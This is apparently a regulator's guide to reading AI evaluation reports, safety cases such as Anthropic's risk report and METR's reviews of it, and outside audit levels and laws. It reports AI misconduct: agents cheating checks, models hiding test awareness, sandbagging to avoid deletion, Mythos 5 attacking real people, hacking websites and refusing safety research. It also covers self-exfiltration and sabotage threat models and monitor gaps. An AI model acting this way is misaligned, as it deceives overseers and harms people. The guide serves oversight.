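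Low rates can also be misleading because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Even at 1.5%, the upper limit in the developer's best case, the chance is about 78%. This calculation too assumes that attempts are independent. If the model always succeeds on 2% of networks and never on the rest, an attacker gains nothing by trying the same network again.

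Even a low rate of cheating can add up over a model's everyday use. The security company Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheat to pass a check without doing the work. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Gray Swan warns that agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. At 0.8%, an agent with 100 independent opportunities would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

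A report should make clear whether a rate is for one attempt or several. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, Gray Swan found that an Nvidia model had a 94.3% probability of compromise "across 15 different attacks". This could mean that the average attack succeeds 94.3% of the time, or that there is a 94.3% chance that at least one of the 15 succeeds. On the second reading, if the attacks were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would succeed about 17% of the time.

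Scores from small tests have wide margins of error. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test with 33 questions about biological weapons. A score near 50% on a test of that length has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. The nine incidents in 43 runs with Mythos 5 give a rate of 21%, with a plausible range of roughly 11% to 35%. That range hardly matters for most decisions, because the model affected real people even at the low end.

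A good report gives the number of tasks, the number of repeats and a confidence interval, and explains how the testers calculated the interval. The official should be wary of a score stated to a decimal place without the number of questions, or of a claimed improvement smaller than the margin of error.

### What did the report leave out?

Omissions are the hardest fault to detect from the report alone. The official can ask the developer for a list of every test it ran on the model, including abandoned ones, and compare the list with the report. Changes in the model used for comparison are easier to spot. Mowshowitz noticed that Google sometimes compared Gemini 4 Argon with one older model and sometimes with another, so that the new model always scored better. The clearest case was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users.

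Three proposals can help an official work out what is missing. None is binding, and they cover different things.

STREAM is a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge, which McCaslin and colleagues wrote after consulting 23 experts. Its 28 criteria cover the threat the test is about, how the testers built and graded the test, elicitation, the model's results, the human or other comparison, and the interpretation. Several are useful for other subjects, such as whether the developer reports what would have proved the conclusion wrong and how long it had to interpret the results before release. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report. STREAM rates only the reporting, so a bad test could score well if the developer described it fully.

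Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. For most tests, two researchers graded the report separately and then settled their differences with a third. They sent their judgements to the companies for comment. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met fully or in part by at least one report, and seven were met by none. No report gave an example question, full details of elicitation or concrete conditions that would have refuted its conclusions. The three researchers had helped to write STREAM. The reports came out before STREAM did, so the gaps don't show that any company broke a promise. The companies were among the most open at the time, so others probably did worse.

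*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) recommends that every report state who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Reports should also explain the reasons for these choices, and their assumptions and limitations. The researchers scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the auditors evaluated, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the developer chose and paid them. An official could therefore usually learn what was tested, but seldom whether the testers had the freedom and means to do it well. An auditor could get full marks for admitting that nobody had reviewed the work, which seems right for a measure of honesty, but the score does not measure the quality of the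 audit.

Researchers have mostly used audit cards and STREAM to grade other people's reports. Evaluators such as SecureBio make more practical use of AEF-1, a standard by Stosz and colleagues at the AI Evaluator Forum. One of its minimum conditions, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". If an evaluator states that it followed AEF-1, an official therefore has evidence about the conditions of the work but still has to ask whether the test was any good. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied the standard to 12 evaluation projects, including some in Africa, and found that it fitted some of the 12 imperfectly because it was designed for third-party tests of developers' systems.

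Even a long report can contain scores that readers have no way to interpret. Mowshowitz found some in Google's 217-page safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Government institutes have not agreed on a report format either. At a meeting of the international network, UK AISI recorded open questions about how flexible report templates should be and how much evaluators should disclose.

### When the model recognises the test

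Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. An implausible company name or an unusually tidy task may reveal the test. According to 凤凰网, UK AISI found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-release test.

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else, so the official needs to know whether recognising the test changed the result. Anthropic looked for internal signs that Mythos 5.2 had treated a situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. It found them in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company said little about how the model's behaviour changed or in which direction. A useful report would compare the model's behaviour on the same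 tasks with and without clues that it is being tested.

A model can recognize that it is being tested without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in UK AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. An evaluator who searched the transcripts for phrases like "this is a test" would have wrongly concluded that evaluation awareness had fallen.

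Evaluators look for such signs in the model's written reasoning, which can also become less reliable. According to 凤凰网, Google has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions, and OpenAI has reported that monitors have become markedly less effective at using GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

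A model that recognises a test of ability may also do badly on purpose. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), UK AISI had found by the end of 2025 that some models could underperform when told to, but had no evidence of any model trying to do so spontaneously. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to protect itself. That test gave the model an obvious motive, so the case is weak evidence of how often models deliberately underperform in ordinary tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical and biological risks. If a report relies on low scores to rule out a danger and doesn't discuss either problem, the official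 should ask why.

Evaluation awareness weakens a reassuring result more than an alarming one. In a hypothetical example, an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would sabotage its users' work. A test flags 90% of sabotaging models if they don't recognise that they are being tested, but only 20% if they do. It also wrongly flags 1% of harmless models.

| | Official's suspicion after a pass | Official's suspicion after a failure |
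|---|---|---|
| Models don't recognise the test | About 1% | About 91% |
| Models recognise the test | About 8% | About 69% |

If models recognise the test, a pass barely changes the official's view, because a sabotaging model would probably have passed too. A failure is still serious evidence of sabotage because, although failures are rare for both kinds of model, a sabotaging model fails 20 times as often as one that isn't sabotaging.

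One objection is that a model may misbehave because it thinks nothing is real, much as a person might shoot someone in a video game. Mythos 5 often reasoned this way when it attacked real people during UK AISI's test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that it is in a simulation. A regulator should probably do the same, because a model that wrongly decides real people are simulated can hurt them.

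Improvements are harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of the test. If two expert teams with unusually good access can't agree on why results improved, a regulator shouldn't credit better training without a further test.

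### Can evaluations show danger but never safety?

A failed red-team attack doesn't prove a system secure, which is a good reason to reject broad claims such as "no serious cyber risk". People who work with evaluations sometimes extend this to say that tests can show danger but never safety, but as a general rule that is wrong about both.

An alarming result can be wrong because the model memorised the answers or cheated, or because the testers tuned their prompts on the questions used for the final score. Charnock and colleagues expect fewer of these false alarms, and fewer missed dangers, if evaluators have better access and more time, because they can then rerun tests and put the results in context. Even when an ability is real, it may not be dangerous. A model that answers virology questions better than an expert has shown knowledge that could help an attacker, but the test doesn't measure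 whether an amateur could use its advice in a laboratory.

A reassuring result can support a safety claim if the claim is narrow enough and the test had a good chance of proving it false. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, frequently refused to do the research. A model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it while pretending to help, so refusals add little to the evidence. If a model refused half of 200 independent tasks and completed the rest without sabotage, the upper bound on its sabotage rate for the tasks it accepted would be about 3%, twice the bound if it had completed all 200 without sabotage.

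The developer of the phone model could make a much better case. It could turn off the safeguards, fine-tune the model for hacking, and run it once on each of 300 different tasks. It could also run the same tests on a model known to have the skill, to show that the tests can detect it. If the phone model failed every task, the official could reasonably accept that this version, with this amount of effort, succeeds on less than about 1% of tasks like these. Whether 1% is low enough is a separate decision, and the result would be only one part of the developer's case that the model is safe.

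Even a sound result can go out of date if someone builds better tools for the model or trains it further on material that the testers never tried. Staufer and colleagues want reports to state what would make a finding obsolete, such as substantial fine-tuning or a change in how people use the model. For the phone model, the developer could list a new version or an add-on that lets the model run other programs, so that the regulator would know when to ask for the test again.

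## Judging a developer's overall case that a model is safe

Developers usually combine many test results with descriptions of their safeguards, monitoring and internal decisions to argue that a model is safe enough to release. Regulators have to judge this argument as well as the tests, because the conclusion can be wrong even if every result is sound. For example, the tests may have covered one way of causing harm when the real danger lies in another.

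### What a Model Report must contain

Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice make their case that a model is safe in a Model Report, which they send to the AI Office before placing the model on the market. Commitment 7 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires much more in this report than the law firm BCLP's summary suggests, which lists the identification, analysis and mitigation of systemic risks.

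Under Measure 7.1, the developer describes how it trained the model, what the model can do and tends to do, and which versions will be available. It also states how it wants the model to behave, including which subjects the model should refuse to help with.

Measure 7.2 matters most for judging the developer's argument. In its Model Report, the developer must justify in detail why it finds the risks acceptable, explain its safety margins and describe how it made the decision. It must also give the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

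The evidence under Measure 7.3 includes the results of all relevant evaluations, how the testers elicited and scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Because the samples are random, the developer can't pick the most flattering transcripts, but five samples will often miss rare behavior. If a model cheats in 5% of runs, five random samples will contain no cheating about 77% of the time. With 60 samples, that falls to about 5%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it probably should whenever a conclusion depends on a behavior being rare.

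The developer must also describe its safeguards and their limitations, and outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. Under Measure 7.4, it must include any available reports by outside evaluators or explain why there were none. Measure 7.5 covers developments that also affect the risks of other models, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for humans to follow.

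Developers must update the report if they have reason to think something has materially undermined their justification. For their most capable models, they generally update it at least every six months. Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public may get only a summary.

### Risk reports and safety cases

Some developers also publish risk reports. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's are due every three to six months and cover the company's models together. They are meant to include threat models, evidence, safeguards and reviews of past decisions. The company decides how to organise them and what to leave out of the public version.

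A periodic report can cover models used only inside a company, which may never need a Model Report because the duty to send one begins when a developer places a model on the market. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 report includes "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and which only Anthropic's staff will use. METR also prefers periodic assessments of a whole company to a separate assessment for each release.

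A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The writer of a safety case starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. A Model Report instead follows a list of required topics, though its justification under Measure 7.2 could take the form of a safety case. An official who receives a long report without this structure should try to write out its claims, because missing steps in the argument are otherwise hard to notice.

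Anthropic has moved towards this format. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a practice version, concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out eight numbered claims.

### Taking "the risk is low" apart

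Anthropic uses "misalignment" to mean that a model acts on reasoning that a well-informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Misalignment is "pervasive" if it occurs across many situations and "context-dependent" if it occurs only in unusual ones that testing could plausibly miss. The company concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low.

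That conclusion depends on which threats Anthropic considered, what the models can do, how they tend to behave, what stops them and whether anyone would notice. The table matches these factors to the main claims.

| Part of the argument | Anthropic's claim | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The threat modelling is sufficient (Claim 7) | A catastrophe by a route that Anthropic didn't consider |
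| Capability | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (Claim 1) | A model that can plan without writing the plan down, or underperform in tests unnoticed |
| Tendency to misbehave | Expected harm from known misalignment is low, and unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely (Claims 2 and 3) | A model that passed the tests because it recognised them |
| Safeguards and monitoring | Safeguards and monitoring are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment, and somewhat likely to if it is unknown and pervasive (Claims 5 and 6) | A faulty sandbox, or activity that no monitor covers |

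The threats a developer considered deserve attention first, because a rating of "low" risk applies only to them. Anthropic considered eight, such as a model copying itself out of the company, planting weaknesses in code or quietly undermining safety research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz objects that the analysis covers deliberate harm but leaves out sloppy work and honest mistakes. He thinks much of the damage in OpenAI's summer incidents was incidental to what the agents were trying to do. He also doubts that dealing with the eight listed threats is much evidence of how the company would deal with an unlisted one, since it had prepared for those eight. An official could ask people outside the company to suggest further threats, then check whether the same safeguards work against them.

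To find out which of the other parts matters most, an official can assume that each one fails in turn. Anthropic expresses risk as the sum, over different kinds of misalignment, of

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nothing prevents

Mowshowitz points out that this is true by definition and that he doesn't know how to measure the terms. But even rough guesses can show which assumption most needs scrutiny. Suppose an official estimates a 5% chance that a model has a hidden tendency to sabotage, a 2% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe, and an 80% chance that safeguards and monitoring would stop it. The overall risk is then 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.02%.

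If nothing would stop the model, the risk rises to 0.1%. It rises to 0.4% if the model certainly has the tendency, and to 1% if the model is certainly capable. With these invented figures, the conclusion depends most on capability.

The actual risk could be higher because the parts of the argument depend on one another. A model that is good at acting covertly can also hide its tendencies from testers and its actions from monitors, so an argument that appears to have three independent protections may have only one. Suppose the official learns that the model is capable, no longer trusts the tests, and raises the 5% to 20%. If the official also expects the monitors to stop only one attempt in five, the risk is 0.2 × 1 × 0.8, or 16%.

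According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. He raises a similar objection to Claim 6. If a model were misaligned across many situations and nobody knew, the company's detection methods would already have failed, so he finds it odd to expect them to limit the damage.

### METR's review of Anthropic's case

In October 2026 METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, which contained material that the public version did not, and called its review relatively lightweight. When METR reviewed the 2025 practice report, it also saw an internal review, received written answers and interviewed staff (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

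The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the models of July 2026 and that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and on alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends.

Other evidence helps explain that weighting. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the company's assessment of the model's alignment. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic admits its models may recognise tests more often, and have a better understanding of how it monitors them, than its researchers believe.

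The monitoring also has gaps. Mowshowitz notes that models had unintended internet access during some of Anthropic's evaluations and hacked real websites, and that the company found out only when OpenAI's incidents prompted it to check its past records. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that six days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors that its monitoring did not cover every deployment and might miss subtle misbehaviour.

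Outsiders can more easily check the claim that a model's capabilities are limited, because many people use the released models and would probably notice if one could do far more than its developer claimed. Public use provides weaker evidence about Model 2, which outsiders can't use, and about covert abilities, which ordinary users might not see. In the report, Anthropic lists among the limitations of its case that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and may change suddenly as they grow.

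Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the methods behind it would have detected a higher risk. This is a serious criticism because a regulator learns little from a method that would give a "low" rating whether or not the risk was higher. Their agreement with Anthropic is therefore a judgement about that summer's models, not an endorsement of how the company assesses risk.

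After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since describing what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But people who read only the public version would have been too confident in this part of the argument, and they could not have known that from what was published.

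Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it. It made no redactions, and METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments but did not change its conclusions. Anthropic did redact a second METR report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Most of the evidence that METR had found most informative is missing from that report. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

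### When the conclusion is right but the argument is poor

METR agreed with one of Anthropic's conclusions but rejected the argument for it. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) found that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and people tend to answer such surveys unreliably. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before automating it fully.

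METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. A regulator should record separately whether the conclusion is right and whether the developer's report supports it. If an official writes only "METR agrees", the developer may submit the same kind of survey for its next model, when no outside evidence is available to make up for the survey's faults.

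### What a regulator should ask for

The October review gives regulators good reason to insist on the unredacted version. McCandlish's reasons for keeping evidence from competitors don't apply to a regulator that can keep it confidential. The Code already gives the AI Office an unredacted Model Report, but officials elsewhere may have only what the public sees. They should at least ask the developer to list what it removed and say whether the conclusion depends on it. METR made a similar disclosure in its study of four developers earlier in 2026, stating that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

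Officials should also ask which premises will stop being true as models improve. "Our safeguards work" may stay true for years if the company maintains them, but "the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm" becomes less likely with every release. Anthropic's case described its models as they were on 15 July, and METR's review appeared 97 days later. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimates Anthropic has been improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the earlier rate, 97 days of progress equals more than six months of progress before the speedup.

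The developer should therefore tie the premise to something measurable. For example, it could say that its case no longer holds if a model completes a hidden side task without the monitor detecting it in more than a set share of trials. The regulator should keep a copy of the original wording, because developers revise their thresholds. Anthropic's August report includes updated thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. A revision may be an improvement, but the regulator should still ask whether the model would have crossed the old threshold.

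It can also be unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Both judgements can be right, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. A regulator should ask for a new case when a model has plausibly crossed such a threshold, and not wait until everyone agrees that the risk is high.

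Finally, the regulator should record what nobody checked. For METR's October review, it might record that the reviewers relied on the company's internal account, did not examine the underlying logs for this purpose, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk. The regulator should also name limited capability as the premise the conclusion depends on, and give the date or event that would reopen the question. How far to trust the reviewers is a separate question that depends partly on their independence.

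### Persuasion or inquiry

Critics of safety cases object that the writer starts from the conclusion that the system is safe. Someone whose job is to show this will look for supporting evidence and may stop once there is enough to convince the reader. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed serious design flaws, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of successful flights was safe anyway. In its report, Anthropic similarly argues that experience with its earlier models makes hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. This argument is reasonable, but it gets weaker the more a new model differs from earlier ones.

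In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, thinks that talk of verifying safety cases is premature. Cotra's reasons are that companies don't make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. If so, a neatly structured safety case could make guesses look like findings.

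The main reply is that structure also makes an argument easier to attack. Mowshowitz could object to Claim 6 because Anthropic had written it down as a separate claim. The same assumption would have been harder to find in a loose narrative about the company's commitment to safety. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them to be shorter and written by people who knew the aircraft, and he proposed calling them "risk cases".

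This reply is convincing only if someone competent attacks the developer's case. A regulator could ask the developer to have staff with no stake in the release write the strongest case that the model is unsafe, and to submit it with the safety case. Anthropic's report includes a critical review, but Claude wrote it. A model shouldn't be the main critic of a case about the safety of its own family of models, although it can find real faults in a document, and Mowshowitz notes that this review raised one of his own concerns.

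An official can also ask which claims the developer weakened or dropped while writing the case. A company that was trying to find out whether its model was safe should be able to name some. Anthropic, for example, described a risk as "low" although its claims pointed to "very low", because it was not certain enough of those claims.

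## Deciding how far to rely on an outside auditor

Suppose that in 2028 officials in Illinois receive a report in which an auditor says that a large developer followed its own safety framework for the past year. The officials didn't choose the auditor, sit in on the interviews or see the company's logs. Before they rely on the report, they need to know how much evidence the auditor had, which parts of the company it examined, and whether it was free to reach a different conclusion.

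### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state an AI Assurance Level (AAL), from 1 to 4, which describes how much confidence readers can place in the auditor's conclusion. The level doesn't grade the company, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are very poor. AALs also differ from Charnock and colleagues' access levels, AL1 to AL3, which describe only what an evaluator can access.

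| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; written statements from the company and a little internal information | Tests for dangerous capabilities, some red teaming, document review, a few interviews | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation; practice that differs from the documents; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment |
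| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to the main systems; samples of logs; computing records; safety cases; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests, extensive red teaming, checking that the audited model is the one in use | Negligence; selective reporting of results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
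| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; relevant internal messages; authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen, study of the models' internals | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs of all infrastructure; weights; physical facilities; several separate audit teams | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, attacks on the verification system itself | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

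The biggest practical difference is between the first two levels. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, while an AAL-2 auditor uses them as a guide and bases the conclusion mainly on direct evidence. In the Illinois example, suppose the framework says that a safety team must approve every release. At AAL-1, the auditor might read the procedure and interview the head of the team. At AAL-2, the auditor would pick several releases, check that each was approved before its launch, and rerun some of the tests the team relied on. An AAL-3 auditor would follow the decisions as the company made them, and an AAL-4 auditor would allow for the possibility that someone had forged the records.

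Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They call these estimates very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and counted METR's review of Anthropic's practice report on sabotage among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An official should therefore be sceptical of any auditor who currently claims to have ruled out deliberate deception.

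The levels are preliminary sketches, and real audits don't always fit them. In their Hugging Face inquiry, METR and Redwood read far more internal transcripts than an AAL-1 auditor would normally see, but they covered only one week of events. When an audit mixes levels like this, a cautious official would draw only those conclusions about the company as a whole that the audit's weakest part supports.

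A regulator also learns little from the level about what happens when a company refuses access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses without good reason. A financial auditor who can't get enough evidence has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. An AI auditor who couldn't see the incident log should do the same, rather than write that the review "identified no incidents".

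### When an auditor is right about a part and wrong about the company

An auditor can describe everything in the audit correctly and still leave readers with the wrong idea of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four kinds. It happens when someone judges a whole company by one part of it, such as a single model.

*Portfolio blindness* means auditing a developer's most visible or best-behaved system and overlooking the others, such as research models, previews for partners and versions made for particular customers. Even a flawless audit of Anthropic's public products in the summer of 2026 would have missed Model 2, the more capable model that only the company's staff use.

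*Configuration drift* happens when the company changes the system around the model after the audit. Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot that can't browse the web, and a month later the company turns browsing on. The weights are the same, but the chatbot can now open a malicious page and follow instructions hidden in it.

Combining safe parts can also produce an unsafe system, a problem Brundage and colleagues call *non-compositional safety*. An auditor who checked OpenAI's test environments one at a time might have approved them all and missed the message board that linked the agents.

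The fourth kind is *boundary mismatch*, where a company protects its product well but its secrets badly. Customers might need strong passwords and face strict limits on use, while a contractor can copy the model's weights from a neglected research server. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards that the auditor approved. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

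To look for these errors, an official can ask the developer for a list of all its models, including internal ones, with each model's tools, permissions and dates of major changes, and then mark what the auditor examined and when. Computing records can help show whether the list is complete. If the listed models account for only 70% of the computing used for training, the rest may have gone into failed experiments or into a model missing from the list. But accounting for computing is technically difficult, and at the lower levels auditors will mostly have to trust the company's figures.

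The dates matter because an annual audit of a company that changes its systems every week goes out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. They would examine things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, review each major release or incident as it happens, and monitor the behaviour of deployed systems continuously.

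### Illinois requires an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. It is the first state law to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year and begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the Act (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

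The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists what the framework must address, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the company's internal use of its models, but the developer decides what to promise on each topic. In the terms of the EU Code of Practice, the audit assesses adherence to the framework but mostly not its adequacy. For example, a developer that promised only to "consider" biological risks before each release could pass the audit by discussing those risks at a meeting.

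The law may even discourage ambitious frameworks, because an auditor can find that a company has broken any precise promise it makes. Officials should therefore read the framework before the audit report. They could also compare each year's framework with the previous one, since a company can get a cleaner audit by promising less.

According to a fact sheet from Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to public bodies, the reporting rules bar the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer. The public gets a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and the audit also goes to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The fact sheet doesn't specify whether these two authorities get the full report or the redacted one. This matters because redactions can hide weaknesses, as METR found when it reviewed Anthropic's August risk report.

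Even a full report gives officials only the auditor's description of the evidence, such as logs, transcripts and staff interviews, which officials may never see themselves. They could check whether the auditor described this material fairly by asking for a small sample that they choose themselves.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped its first audit might pay no more in penalties than it had saved. Bad publicity would probably deter a large company more than the fine would.

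### California regulates the auditors

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI. Neither obliges a developer to have an audit.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, and from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Auditors therefore assess a company's controls against the relevant state law, such as SB 53's rules on safety frameworks. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon would probably not count unless a company needed it to comply with a state law. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

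The auditor gives the report to the audited company. The report must cover the results and supporting documentation, possible remedies for each fault, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. It must also describe the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in access. An official who obtains such a report should probably read the limitations first.

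The law doesn't require anyone to send the audit report to the state. The Government Operations Agency, which runs the registry, receives the auditor's business details, certifications and standard operating procedure, and the auditor may redact trade secrets. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years, and the agency can obtain information when it investigates a complaint. The state will therefore usually know how an auditor claims to work but little about what the auditor found.

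SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above the registry. Auditors can apply to become "independent verification organisations" by showing that they can assess the risks of an AI system and explain their methods. The agency can suspend or remove them for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity. Each organisation reports annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but doesn't have to include the results of its audits.

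The successive drafts of SB 813, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), show that legislators changed their minds about how much an audit should count. Under one early draft, a developer that was sued over an injury could have defended itself by showing that a state-approved body had certified the model. Under a later draft, courts would have presumed that such a developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, the fact that an audit took place is relevant to a lawsuit but doesn't decide it. It is sensible for regulators to give audits the same weight.

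Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, issued on 18 September, speeds up both laws. The agency must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months early, and finish its main work on the registry by 1 December 2027, about a year early, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Mondaq still gives 2029 as the start of the ban on unregistered auditors, so for about a year developers can choose between registered and unregistered auditors.

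| Law | What the auditor examines | Criterion | What the state receives | What usually stays with the auditor and the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
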